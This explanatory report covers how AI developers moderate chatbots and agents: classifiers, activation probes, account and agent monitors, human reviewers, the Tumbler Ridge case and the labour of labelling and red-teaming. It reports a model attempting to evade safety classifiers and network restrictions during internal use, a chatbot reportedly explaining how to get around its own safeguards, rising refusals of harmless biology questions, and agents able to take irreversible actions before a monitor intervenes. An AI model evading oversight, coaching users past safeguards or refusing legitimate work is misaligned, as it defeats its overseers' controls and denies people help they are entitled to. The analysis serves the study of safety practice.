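In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also monitor the model's internal calculations for patterns that suggest it is about to produce something harmful. If they detect one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue, in which case a researcher might notice only a short pause.

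Every conversation also goes through a two-stage check. A fast classifier first checks whether the user's messages or the model's answers concern a restricted subject. It doesn't assess danger, so it should flag the virus question whoever asks it. A slower language model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. Like a platform's lower threshold, the first stage keeps most harmless material away from the slower model.

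OpenAI lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment among the kinds of help this system restricts in addition to the model's own refusals. The safety reasoner might therefore block an answer that the model gives the researcher. His employer can apply to a trusted-access programme, which allows vetted organisations some of this help. OpenAI still monitors these organisations' conversations and blocks the most dangerous requests.

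Vetting users can greatly change what a model will do for them. One of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests involves writing proof-of-concept exploits, programs that show a security flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% under the settings for vetted defenders.

OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that their mistakes are less likely to coincide. Researchers could test directly whether this works by taking the dangerous requests that the model wrongly answered and counting how many the classifiers caught.

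Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, uses a similar design for the cyber safeguards on its model Claude Opus 5. According to the security company NeuralTrust, a probe screens the model's internal activations in all traffic and passes flagged conversations to a language model trained as a classifier. Users can ask Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but the safeguards block the same request for compiled programs because attackers make that request more often. Vetted defenders can have such blocks lifted.

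Anthropic also offers one model in two configurations. Claude Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners, while Claude Fable 5 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) plus extra safeguards for general release. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on tests that don't trigger its classifiers, but closer to an older model, Opus 4.8, on tests that do. The gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on those tests roughly indicates how much performance legitimate users in restricted fields lose because of the safeguards.

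### Catch rates and false alarms

OpenAI's card gives results from two tests of how Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, handle requests about biology. OpenAI ran one on the models without classifiers, using prompts from real use, red-teaming and invented data that it had kept out of training. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran the other on versions with safeguards.

| Test | Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
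|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, model alone | Severe requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI, model alone | Dual-use requests handled safely | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI, model alone | Harmless requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio, with safeguards | Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio, with safeguards | Harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

The version with more layers stopped a smaller share of harmful requests, but the two tests used different prompts and different definitions of success. OpenAI counted any safe answer, while SecureBio counted refusals, including answers that a panel of models rated as having no substance. SecureBio had noted when testing Sol that the answers that got through varied in how risky they were. The remaining 17.1% therefore isn't the share of requests for which Astra gave dangerous help.

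In both tests, Astra stopped more harmful requests than Sol but also refused more harmless ones. In OpenAI's test, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%, which the company calls a slight regression. In SecureBio's test, they rose from about 1% to 4.7%.

Because dangerous requests are rare, most refusals may be false alarms, as with the flagged posts in a moderator's queue. If, hypothetically, 100 of every 100,000 biology questions were dangerous, then at SecureBio's rates the system would refuse 83 of those and about 4,700 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its refusals would stop anything dangerous. The true figure is probably higher, since most students' questions are easier to recognise as harmless than the ones in a test. A refusal also does less damage than a wrongful removal if the user can rephrase the question.

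OpenAI's monitor for its earlier models o3 and o4-mini blocked 98.7% of risky biological and chemical prompts in tests, according to Nerdschalk, a technology site. A higher figure for the older system doesn't mean it was safer than Astra's unless both were tested with the same prompts and the same definition of a block.

*Claude Opus 5*, by the commentator thezvi, recounts Anthropic's figures on how often its classifiers trigger. Anthropic expected those on Opus 5 to trigger 85% less often than before, and on one set of tasks, FrontierBench, the rate fell from 42% to 5%. Anthropic says false alarms fell a lot. Some of the drop may come from the more permissive rule on source code and some from better detection. But a trigger rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests get through.

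These rates all concern single requests or tasks, but OpenAI argues in its system card for GPT-5.6 that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. Suppose someone needs five dangerous answers, each with a 17.1% chance of getting through. If the chances were independent, the probability of getting all five on the first try would be about 1 in 6,800. They aren't independent in practice, because wording that works once may work again, and the person can also retry after a refusal. The developer therefore has to notice repeated attempts.

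### Watching accounts and agents

OpenAI's software looks across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single message would reveal. An account that passes a certain level of biological, chemical or cyber risk may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a manual one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, ask the user to apply for trusted access, restrict some capabilities or suspend the account. OpenAI can also switch the model to a stricter setting, in which the model refuses many dual-use requests it would normally answer.

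The virus researcher could run into these measures if he asks similar questions every day. OpenAI admits that acting against whole accounts is a "coarse tool" that may flag valuable work. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone else who uses the product.

A newer safeguard monitors the model instead of the user. Astra can work as an agent that carries out long tasks with software tools, and it might delete files or move private data without permission. A monitor checks the agent's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end the conversation if it detects something serious. The monitor doesn't approve each step in advance, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes. When OpenAI uses Astra internally, similar monitoring alerts staff, who can stop the work.

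During internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic's monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions, according to the company's system card. That could still mean almost 100 cases per million completions, and the rate excludes any attempts the monitoring missed.

### Staff who read flagged conversations

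People play a larger part in deciding what to do about users who may be planning violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching first flag a conversation or account, and trained reviewers then read the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time.

A reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for closer human review. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the account and any others it knows belong to the same person. Users can appeal.

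Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria, and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI tells the police. In rare cases, reviewers also help decide whether to alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's, if the teenager shows signs of acute distress.

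OpenAI's documents differ on how much of the flagged material people read. The April 2026 statement says trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations. *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May, says only that OpenAI's team "may review" flagged content. The Astra card mentions manual review of risky accounts "in certain cases". The documents may differ because they cover different risks, but users can't tell from them whether a person has read a conversation that software flagged.

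OpenAI doesn't say in any of these documents how many reviewers it has, who employs them or how long they spend on each case. A conversation with a chatbot can run to hundreds of messages, and a reviewer may have to read a good part of it to tell whether it is about a violent novel or a real plan. The time allowed per case probably matters at least as much for these reviewers as it does for a moderator reviewing a 20-second video.

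### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Police said she shot her mother and stepbrother at home before attacking a school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

Over several days that month, she had described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system had flagged them. OpenAI classed this as misuse in "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police, according to a letter to the Canadian government from OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026).

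The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, gave a fuller account of the review. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* reports that some urged the company to do so, but that its leaders decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral, though O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any disagreement.

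Software had detected the account and people had reviewed it, so whether the police were told depended on OpenAI's threshold for contacting them. The company required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), and found no credible or imminent planning. It told CityNews that it tries not to report people too readily because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

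The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the danger may not have been imminent in June 2025. The police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A call from OpenAI would have given them new information, but nobody can know whether it would have prevented the shooting.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. The old criteria seem to have relied heavily on such details, like the test for credible threats in Facebook's leaked manual. Such a test can miss someone who repeatedly discusses violence without describing a plan.

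Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had changed the criteria, a day after the company left similar questions unanswered. The date matters because a company that loosens its criteria can then review the accounts it banned under the old ones. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, later asked for a similar review, in which OpenAI would reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the police.

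The ban had also failed because Van Rootselaar used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning users missed. The company found it only after her name became public. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, a direct contact for Canadian police and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the software flags violence.

Canadians disagreed about how to respond. The government and OpenAI reportedly discussed having Canadian experts judge which flagged conversations to report, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) favours openness about how companies handle such cases over more reports to the police. In September British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company had failed to warn the police, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*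 (Tech Times UK, 2026).

A lower threshold would expose many harmless people to the police, though the case for it is easy to see after a massacre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see 2,000 accounts a year with violent scenarios like these and that five of the users will go on to attack someone. Referring all of them would also report 1,995 other people to the police. A stricter rule that picked out 100 accounts, including three of the attackers, would spare 1,898 of those people but miss two attackers. Outsiders can't weigh this choice properly unless OpenAI publishes how many accounts it flags, how many it refers and how many referrals the police found useful.

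### Labelling text for a filter

Before anyone reads a flagged conversation, other workers have helped build the software that flags it. In the best-known case, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, OpenAI hired Sama, the vendor that also employed Facebook moderators in Kenya, to label passages of text about violence, hatred and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter for toxic language. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that the Kenyan workers took home less than $2 an hour.

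Some of this labelling now requires specialists. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples that OpenAI used to test Astra's misuse monitor, since an ordinary labeller couldn't reliably tell a routine laboratory question from a dangerous one. For the o3 and o4-mini monitor, red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours flagging unsafe conversations for use in training. Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output before its release so that the developer can fix the weakness.

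### The AURA study

*AURA* covers moderation, labelling and red-teaming together. In the summer of 2023, researchers from the University of Minnesota and Microsoft surveyed 67 people who did at least one of these jobs and interviewed 22. They later tested their recommendations in workshops with 14 people. Of the 22 interviewees, 16 moderated content, 16 labelled data and seven did red-teaming. Only eight did just one of the three. In the survey, 24 of the 51 moderators also labelled data.

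The researchers recruited people through technology companies, vendors and personal referrals. More than three-quarters of survey respondents were full-time employees, and all had some education beyond school. The study is therefore a poor guide to the lives of workers like those at Sama. It is more useful for comparing the three kinds of work, though only nine respondents were red-teamers.

Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful material, usually in stretches of about an hour and a half, while most of the people surveyed spent 30 to 40 hours a week. But red-teamers often had to write the material themselves. One read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there, then worked out with the team what to test.

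Trying to make a model produce something harmful can put red-teamers in conflict with their own values. The researchers found that the better people did at this, the worse they could feel about it. Some used prepared lists of prompts, and one said it was a relief not to have invented the words. When the researchers presented their findings at the workshops, however, moral injury was among the three problems that participants were least likely to recognise as accurate. The distress may be specific to certain tasks, and only one workshop participant identified as an AI tester.

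A team also has to decide who tests what. One red-teamer argued that a group of white men shouldn't be the only people testing a feature, because people with other experiences would notice different problems. The same person warned that repeatedly reading offensive claims about one's own group can have lasting effects. If a manager always gives anti-Black prompts to the team's only Black member, the tests may improve, but that person has to do the most painful work.

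Red-teamers were less likely to receive support. Everyone surveyed had access to professional help such as therapy, and 48 of the 67 had used it, but only five of the nine red-teamers had. Some did too little red-teaming to feel they needed help. One interviewee said the wellbeing sessions weren't open to vendor staff.

Many participants complained that employers measured their work by hours and volume without considering how disturbing the material was. One moderator would probably skip career training because it would cut into required production hours. Some participants were promoted, but another saw no route to promotion and expected to learn new skills and leave. The researchers recommended honest job descriptions, adjustable viewing tools, varied support and proper career paths. They asked workers whether these ideas sounded right but didn't test whether the changes improved anyone's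 health or accuracy.

Participants expected demand for red-teaming to grow, and one described a team that was "always overbooked" as its company released more AI features. Several thought automation would not replace them, an expectation that now looks mistaken for moderators at Meta.

Red-teaming has become partly automated too. OpenAI uses attacker models to search for weaknesses in Astra, and one measured part of that testing took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. The company also gave four private organisations special access that showed which layer had blocked each attempt. Their testers combined human expertise with automated methods and found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness. OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with developing exploits, and the company added defences against them.

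## Which findings from platforms carry over to generative models

People who red-team chatbots or read flagged conversations do work that resembles moderation, so research on platforms may help predict the problems they will face. Gahntz (2023) made this comparison in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) develop it more fully in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*.

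Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teaming with the early years of commercial moderation. The list of harms is almost the same, from graphic violence to child abuse. Platforms and AI companies both discovered many of these problems through user complaints and bad press, then decided in private what counted as harmful. Platforms at first relied on their own engineers and other employees, who often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. AI companies also started with their own staff and have since added outside experts, volunteers and crowdworkers. Gillespie and colleagues worry that AI companies will repeat the platforms' mistakes, including secrecy and poor working conditions.

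The essay's four authors all work at Microsoft Research, but it uses no internal information and presents no new data. It suggests what to look for in AI companies but doesn't establish that those things are present. Direct evidence now shows that some findings from platforms carry over to generative models. Others are plausible, with a good argument but only indirect evidence, and others are still untested.

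### Reviewers can only correct what reaches them

In the earlier worked example, better moderators wouldn't have caught the 500 rule-breaking posts that scored below the lower threshold, because nobody read those posts. Gillespie and colleagues don't apply this reasoning to chatbots, but it applies to OpenAI's process as the company describes it, because software picks the conversations that staff read.

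The Tumbler Ridge case supports this finding. OpenAI's software missed Jesse Van Rootselaar's second account, so reviewers could not respond to her return.

Her first account is the best counterexample. The software flagged it and people read it, so the outcome depended on their decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, better detection would have made no difference to the first account.

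A developer needs to know which of these problems is larger. Suppose 100 users are planning violence, the software flags 80 of them, and reviewers refer half of those to the police. Perfect software would raise the number of referrals from 40 to 50, but perfect reviewers would raise it to 80. If the software instead flags only 50 and reviewers refer 40 of them, perfect software would raise referrals to 80 and perfect reviewers only to 50. Both systems refer 40 people, so to tell them apart, the developer would have to examine some conversations that the software didn't flag.

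This finding holds for people who review conversations, but most of the evidence comes from one well-documented case. Outsiders don't know how often the software misses a dangerous account. The finding also doesn't apply to red-teamers, who look for failures without waiting for a classifier to flag anything.

### Whose judgement an accuracy figure reflects

A moderator's accuracy score measures agreement with an auditor. Gillespie and colleagues raise a similar issue about AI companies, which rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful. In an early project, Anthropic asked several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly and to judge whether its answers were harmful. Other people might have judged them differently. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that what it means to "break" a model depends on the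 context.

A small experiment in South Korea shows how much the treatment of ambiguous cases can affect a measured success rate. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, which many Koreans regard as inferior. The participants tried to make chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, produce demeaning stereotypes about people like them. They made 82 attempts and themselves rated 52 as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures, and 80% if they count as successes.

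Harm ratings also depend on who the raters are. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which red-teamers who belonged to the stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. A company could therefore report less harm from the same model by hiring different raters.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested two models trained to detect unsafe chatbot prompts and answers, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, on Bluesky posts, using Bluesky's own policy. Neither did better than general-purpose models. The study found that safety models trained on a fixed list of harms couldn't adapt well to a different policy, while those designed to accept a new policy caught most unsafe posts but also flagged too many harmless ones. A filter that performs well under its developer's definitions of harm can therefore perform badly under another policy. Some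 of the difference may also arise because social media posts don't look much like questions to a chatbot.

Some tests of a model don't depend on anyone's opinion, however. A program written to exploit a security flaw either works or doesn't, so figures on what a model can do are often more reliable than moderation figures. But testing safeguards usually requires judging whether the model should have answered. SecureBio, for example, relied on a panel of models to judge some of Astra's answers.

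Even apparently clear categories leave room for disagreement. While at Facebook, Dave Willner noticed that employees with technical expertise only sometimes agreed on what constituted child sexual abuse material, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a talk he gave. Accuracy has been shown to depend on the chosen judge for generative models too, at least for stereotypes and for harms that a written policy defines.

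### Policies still need interpreting

Willner has worked in trust and safety for nearly two decades. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (2026), he writes that the hardest part was always interpreting the policy, rather than the number of posts. Interpreting it means turning a nuanced human judgement into something a machine can apply consistently. He now runs a company that develops AI for this purpose.

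Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, doubt that a language model can take over this work just because it can read the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works by applying a written policy it is given. Neumann and colleagues call this general approach "policy-as-prompt" and give two main reasons why it isn't enough.

Developers train generative models to put the model maker's instructions above those of a company using the model, and the company's above those of its users. A platform's moderation policy is therefore only one layer of instructions, and the model may not follow it if it conflicts with a higher one. When human moderators interpret the rules, they discuss difficult cases, and communities change their norms as they do so. But if staff start rewording rules so that a model will interpret them correctly, the model's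 limitations can begin to shape the community's norms.

In his talk, Willner argued that language models have better short-term memory than moderators and make more consistent decisions. Moderators in India replaced long guidelines with short lists of dos and don'ts, which supports his point. But consistency doesn't help with cases the policy's writers didn't foresee. If the policy is to report only users who name a target and a time, a perfectly consistent model won't report anyone who names neither.

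OpenAI has had to reinterpret its own policy in this way. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer Van Rootselaar's first account to the police. The company was applying changed criteria to the same conversations as in June 2025.

A different approach would rely less on detailed rules. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, recommends putting most of the effort into training models to answer as a thoughtful expert would. The author works with Forum AI, which sells evaluations based on experts' standards, so they have an interest in this approach. Someone would still have to choose the experts and decide what to do when they disagree.

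Field research shows that a policy needs continuing interpretation when people apply it. The same is plausibly true when a model applies it, but Neumann and colleagues, who argue this carefully, report no experiment. A useful test would give a model and a group of policy specialists the same unforeseen cases and check whether the model recognised that the policy didn't settle them.

### Fewer people, fewer fresh labels

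A platform that replaces its moderators also loses fresh labels and the people who might notice a new scam or insult. Neumann and colleagues similarly argue that when volunteers stop applying their community's rules, they lose expertise, and the community loses some of the feedback that keeps its rules up to date. A language model can't easily make up for this because it learned from how people used words in the past.

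AI developers may be able to generate replacement labels. Participants in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), a study of the trust and safety field, discussed using generative models to write artificial examples for training and testing classifiers. They thought this could also reduce how much harmful material moderators have to see. A developer could produce thousands of variations on a known scam without waiting for anyone to report them. But a model can't write realistic examples of a new insult it doesn't know, and the participants cautioned that such models must understand other languages, cultural context and coded terms.

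Chatbot users also provide some feedback. Gillespie and colleagues describe ChatGPT's thumbs-down button, which lets a user choose a reason such as "Not factually correct" or "Refused when it shouldn't have". They found it unclear how these complaints reach the people who design the model. Like appeals on platforms, the complaints are probably better at revealing wrongful refusals than failures to refuse, because someone who asked for dangerous instructions and got them has no reason to object.

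A company that outsources its labelling can also lose its supply of labels quickly. Arends (2026) interviewed a Kenyan worker for *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*. The worker, called Grace in the article, helped train Meta's AI systems while working for Sama. In February 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Meta's smart glasses captured intimate recordings. Grace said that Meta emptied the workers' queues around midnight on the day of the report. In April Sama announced that it would make her and more than 1,000 colleagues redundant, after Meta gave notice that it would end the work in Nairobi. Arends doesn't report whether Meta moved the labelling elsewhere or whether any model got worse.

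None of these sources measures how a generative model's error rate changes after its developer cuts human review, so this finding is untested for generative models. A developer could test it by keeping human labels for a random half of its harm categories and using artificial labels for the rest. After six months, experts could judge new conversations from both halves. If the artificial labels worked as well, the error rates should have changed by about the same amount in each half. The test would need to include new slang and new kinds of fraud, since a model can already label the old ones.

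### Where the distressing work goes

Automation can move distressing material from moderators to the people who build and test the software. Gillespie and colleagues expect red-teaming to remain necessary for as long as people use generative AI, and warn that automating part of it could make the remaining workers even less visible. Participants in *AURA* similarly said that others often didn't notice red-teaming until a model produced something harmful.

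Labellers also see disturbing material. AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of workers who sort and annotate material to teach a model to write autopsy reports. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that workers in Kenya train AI, moderate content and do the work behind sex chatbots. In *Trauma behind the algorithm*, Ryan (2026) analyses labellers and moderators as one group because both may have to watch torture, murder and child sexual abuse.

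Red-teamers may face an additional risk because they help to create the material. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor". A red-teamer pretends to be someone malicious, gets the model to produce something harmful, records it and starts again. They compare this with other situations where people take an active part in something distressing. American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than those who had not, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen. In a virtual-reality experiment, people showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real. The stress was weaker, but still measurable, when they communicated with her only by text.

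These comparisons make the risk to red-teamers believable but don't show how large it is, since killing someone is very different from typing a racist prompt. Pendse and colleagues also overstate the evidence about moderators. They write that 93.1% of the 188 moderators in the anonymous survey had moderate to severe distress, but the survey's figure was 34.6%.

Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence from questionnaires that participants filled in before and after a 45-minute red-teaming session. Distress and negative feelings rose by about one standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers usually consider a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma against their universities and rated their own group's standing somewhat lower, though their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough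 that the researchers recommended follow-up support.

People can evidently find this work both upsetting and worthwhile. Fourteen participants said 45 minutes wasn't long enough and were disappointed to stop. They quickly learned to draw on their own experience of discrimination to attack the model. One participant, a private tutor, based a prompt on how wealthy parents might talk about a tutor from a regional university. Many felt they were helping to protect others. According to Pendse and colleagues, red-teamers in an Anthropic study also felt positively about their tasks.

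Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of the distress might have come from thinking about discrimination for 45 minutes rather than from the chatbot. They also measured distress only immediately afterwards, so it's unclear how long it lasted. But they had excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma, monitored everyone for distress and offered a guided meditation, and an employer who takes less care could easily do more harm. Low use of support services wouldn't prove that workers were fine. Gillespie and colleagues make this point about a public red-teaming event in 2023 with more than 2,000 volunteers, where nobody used the on-call therapists and the organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe.

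These studies show that red-teaming can distress people in the short term. Disturbing work may also move from moderators to labellers and red-teamers when a company automates its moderation. This is plausible but not shown, because the studies didn't count how many hours each group spent on disturbing material before and after the change. Some of the labelling is additional work, since Sama's workers were labelling violent text for OpenAI years before Meta began replacing moderators with language models.

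### Where the comparison breaks down

A platform that removes an insult can't stop the next user from writing it, but an AI developer can retrain its model to stop writing such insults for anyone. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* explains that a social network stores, ranks and recommends posts with separate systems, while a generative model does the equivalent of all three. A correction to the model, or a mistake such as Astra's additional refusals of harmless biology questions, can therefore have a much wider effect than a moderator's decision.

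Producing the output may also make the developer more responsible for it. The same essay describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after developing an intense relationship with one of its chatbots. A US federal judge rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's responses. The case settled in early 2026, so higher courts have not decided the question.

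Most conversations with chatbots are private. Moderators often learn about a harmful post because another user reports it or because it spreads suspiciously fast, but nobody else sees a harmful answer in a private chat. In September, seven months after the shooting, the public learned from an American journalist what was in some of Van Rootselaar's conversations. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, writes that, according to the journalist's findings, the chatbot had explained to Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards.

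Researchers have limited access too. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relied on 22 interviews with AI practitioners because companies usually keep red-teaming confidential, which limits fieldwork. To get more accurate recollections, the researchers based their questions on datasets and articles the participants had already published. The method is sensible, but it will miss most of what companies never publish.

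In one respect, outsiders can learn more about chatbots than about platforms. They can send a chatbot the same prompt a hundred times and record the answers, but they can't see the posts a platform has removed. Kim and colleagues' participants, for example, could test widely used models without any company's permission. Such tests show what someone can get a model to produce, but not how often ordinary users get the same result.

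A refusal also gives an outsider little to review. When a platform removes a photograph, a second moderator can look at it and reverse the decision. When a chatbot refuses a question, it may never have written an answer, so a reviewer can judge only the question. Many users will rephrase the question or give up. Platforms' reversal rates are poor measures of accuracy, but developers may not have even those for refusals. Neumann and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest moderation decisions, and that models should only assist with them because models can't take responsibility. A developer could let users contest some refusals by sending the request to a person, at least for professional uses where a wrongful refusal has serious consequences.

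A chatbot and the model that filters its output may also share blind spots, much as moderators and the classifiers trained on their labels do. Llama Guard 4, for instance, is a specialised version of a model in the same family as the Llama 4 chatbots. If neither the chatbot nor the filter recognises a coded insult, the chatbot may repeat it and the filter may let it through. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compares how well safety models and their base models perform, but doesn't measure whether they make the same mistakes. OpenAI hasn't published how many of Astra's mistakes its separately trained classifiers catch.

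Review can also come too late. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* notes that most teams show users an answer while the software is still checking it, because they assume most answers are fine. If the software then flags a dangerous instruction, the user may already have read it. The problem is worse with agents, because a company may never recover a database that an agent deleted, whereas a platform can restore a photograph that it removed by mistake.

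Suppose an agent takes an action every two seconds and a monitor needs 30 seconds to recognise a problem. The agent will take about 15 more actions before the monitor stops it. If the agent instead waits for a 30-second check before every action, a 200-action task will take more than an hour and a half instead of about seven minutes. If only five of those actions are irreversible, checking just those five would add two and a half minutes. But someone has to list the irreversible actions in advance, and an agent with new tools will find others.
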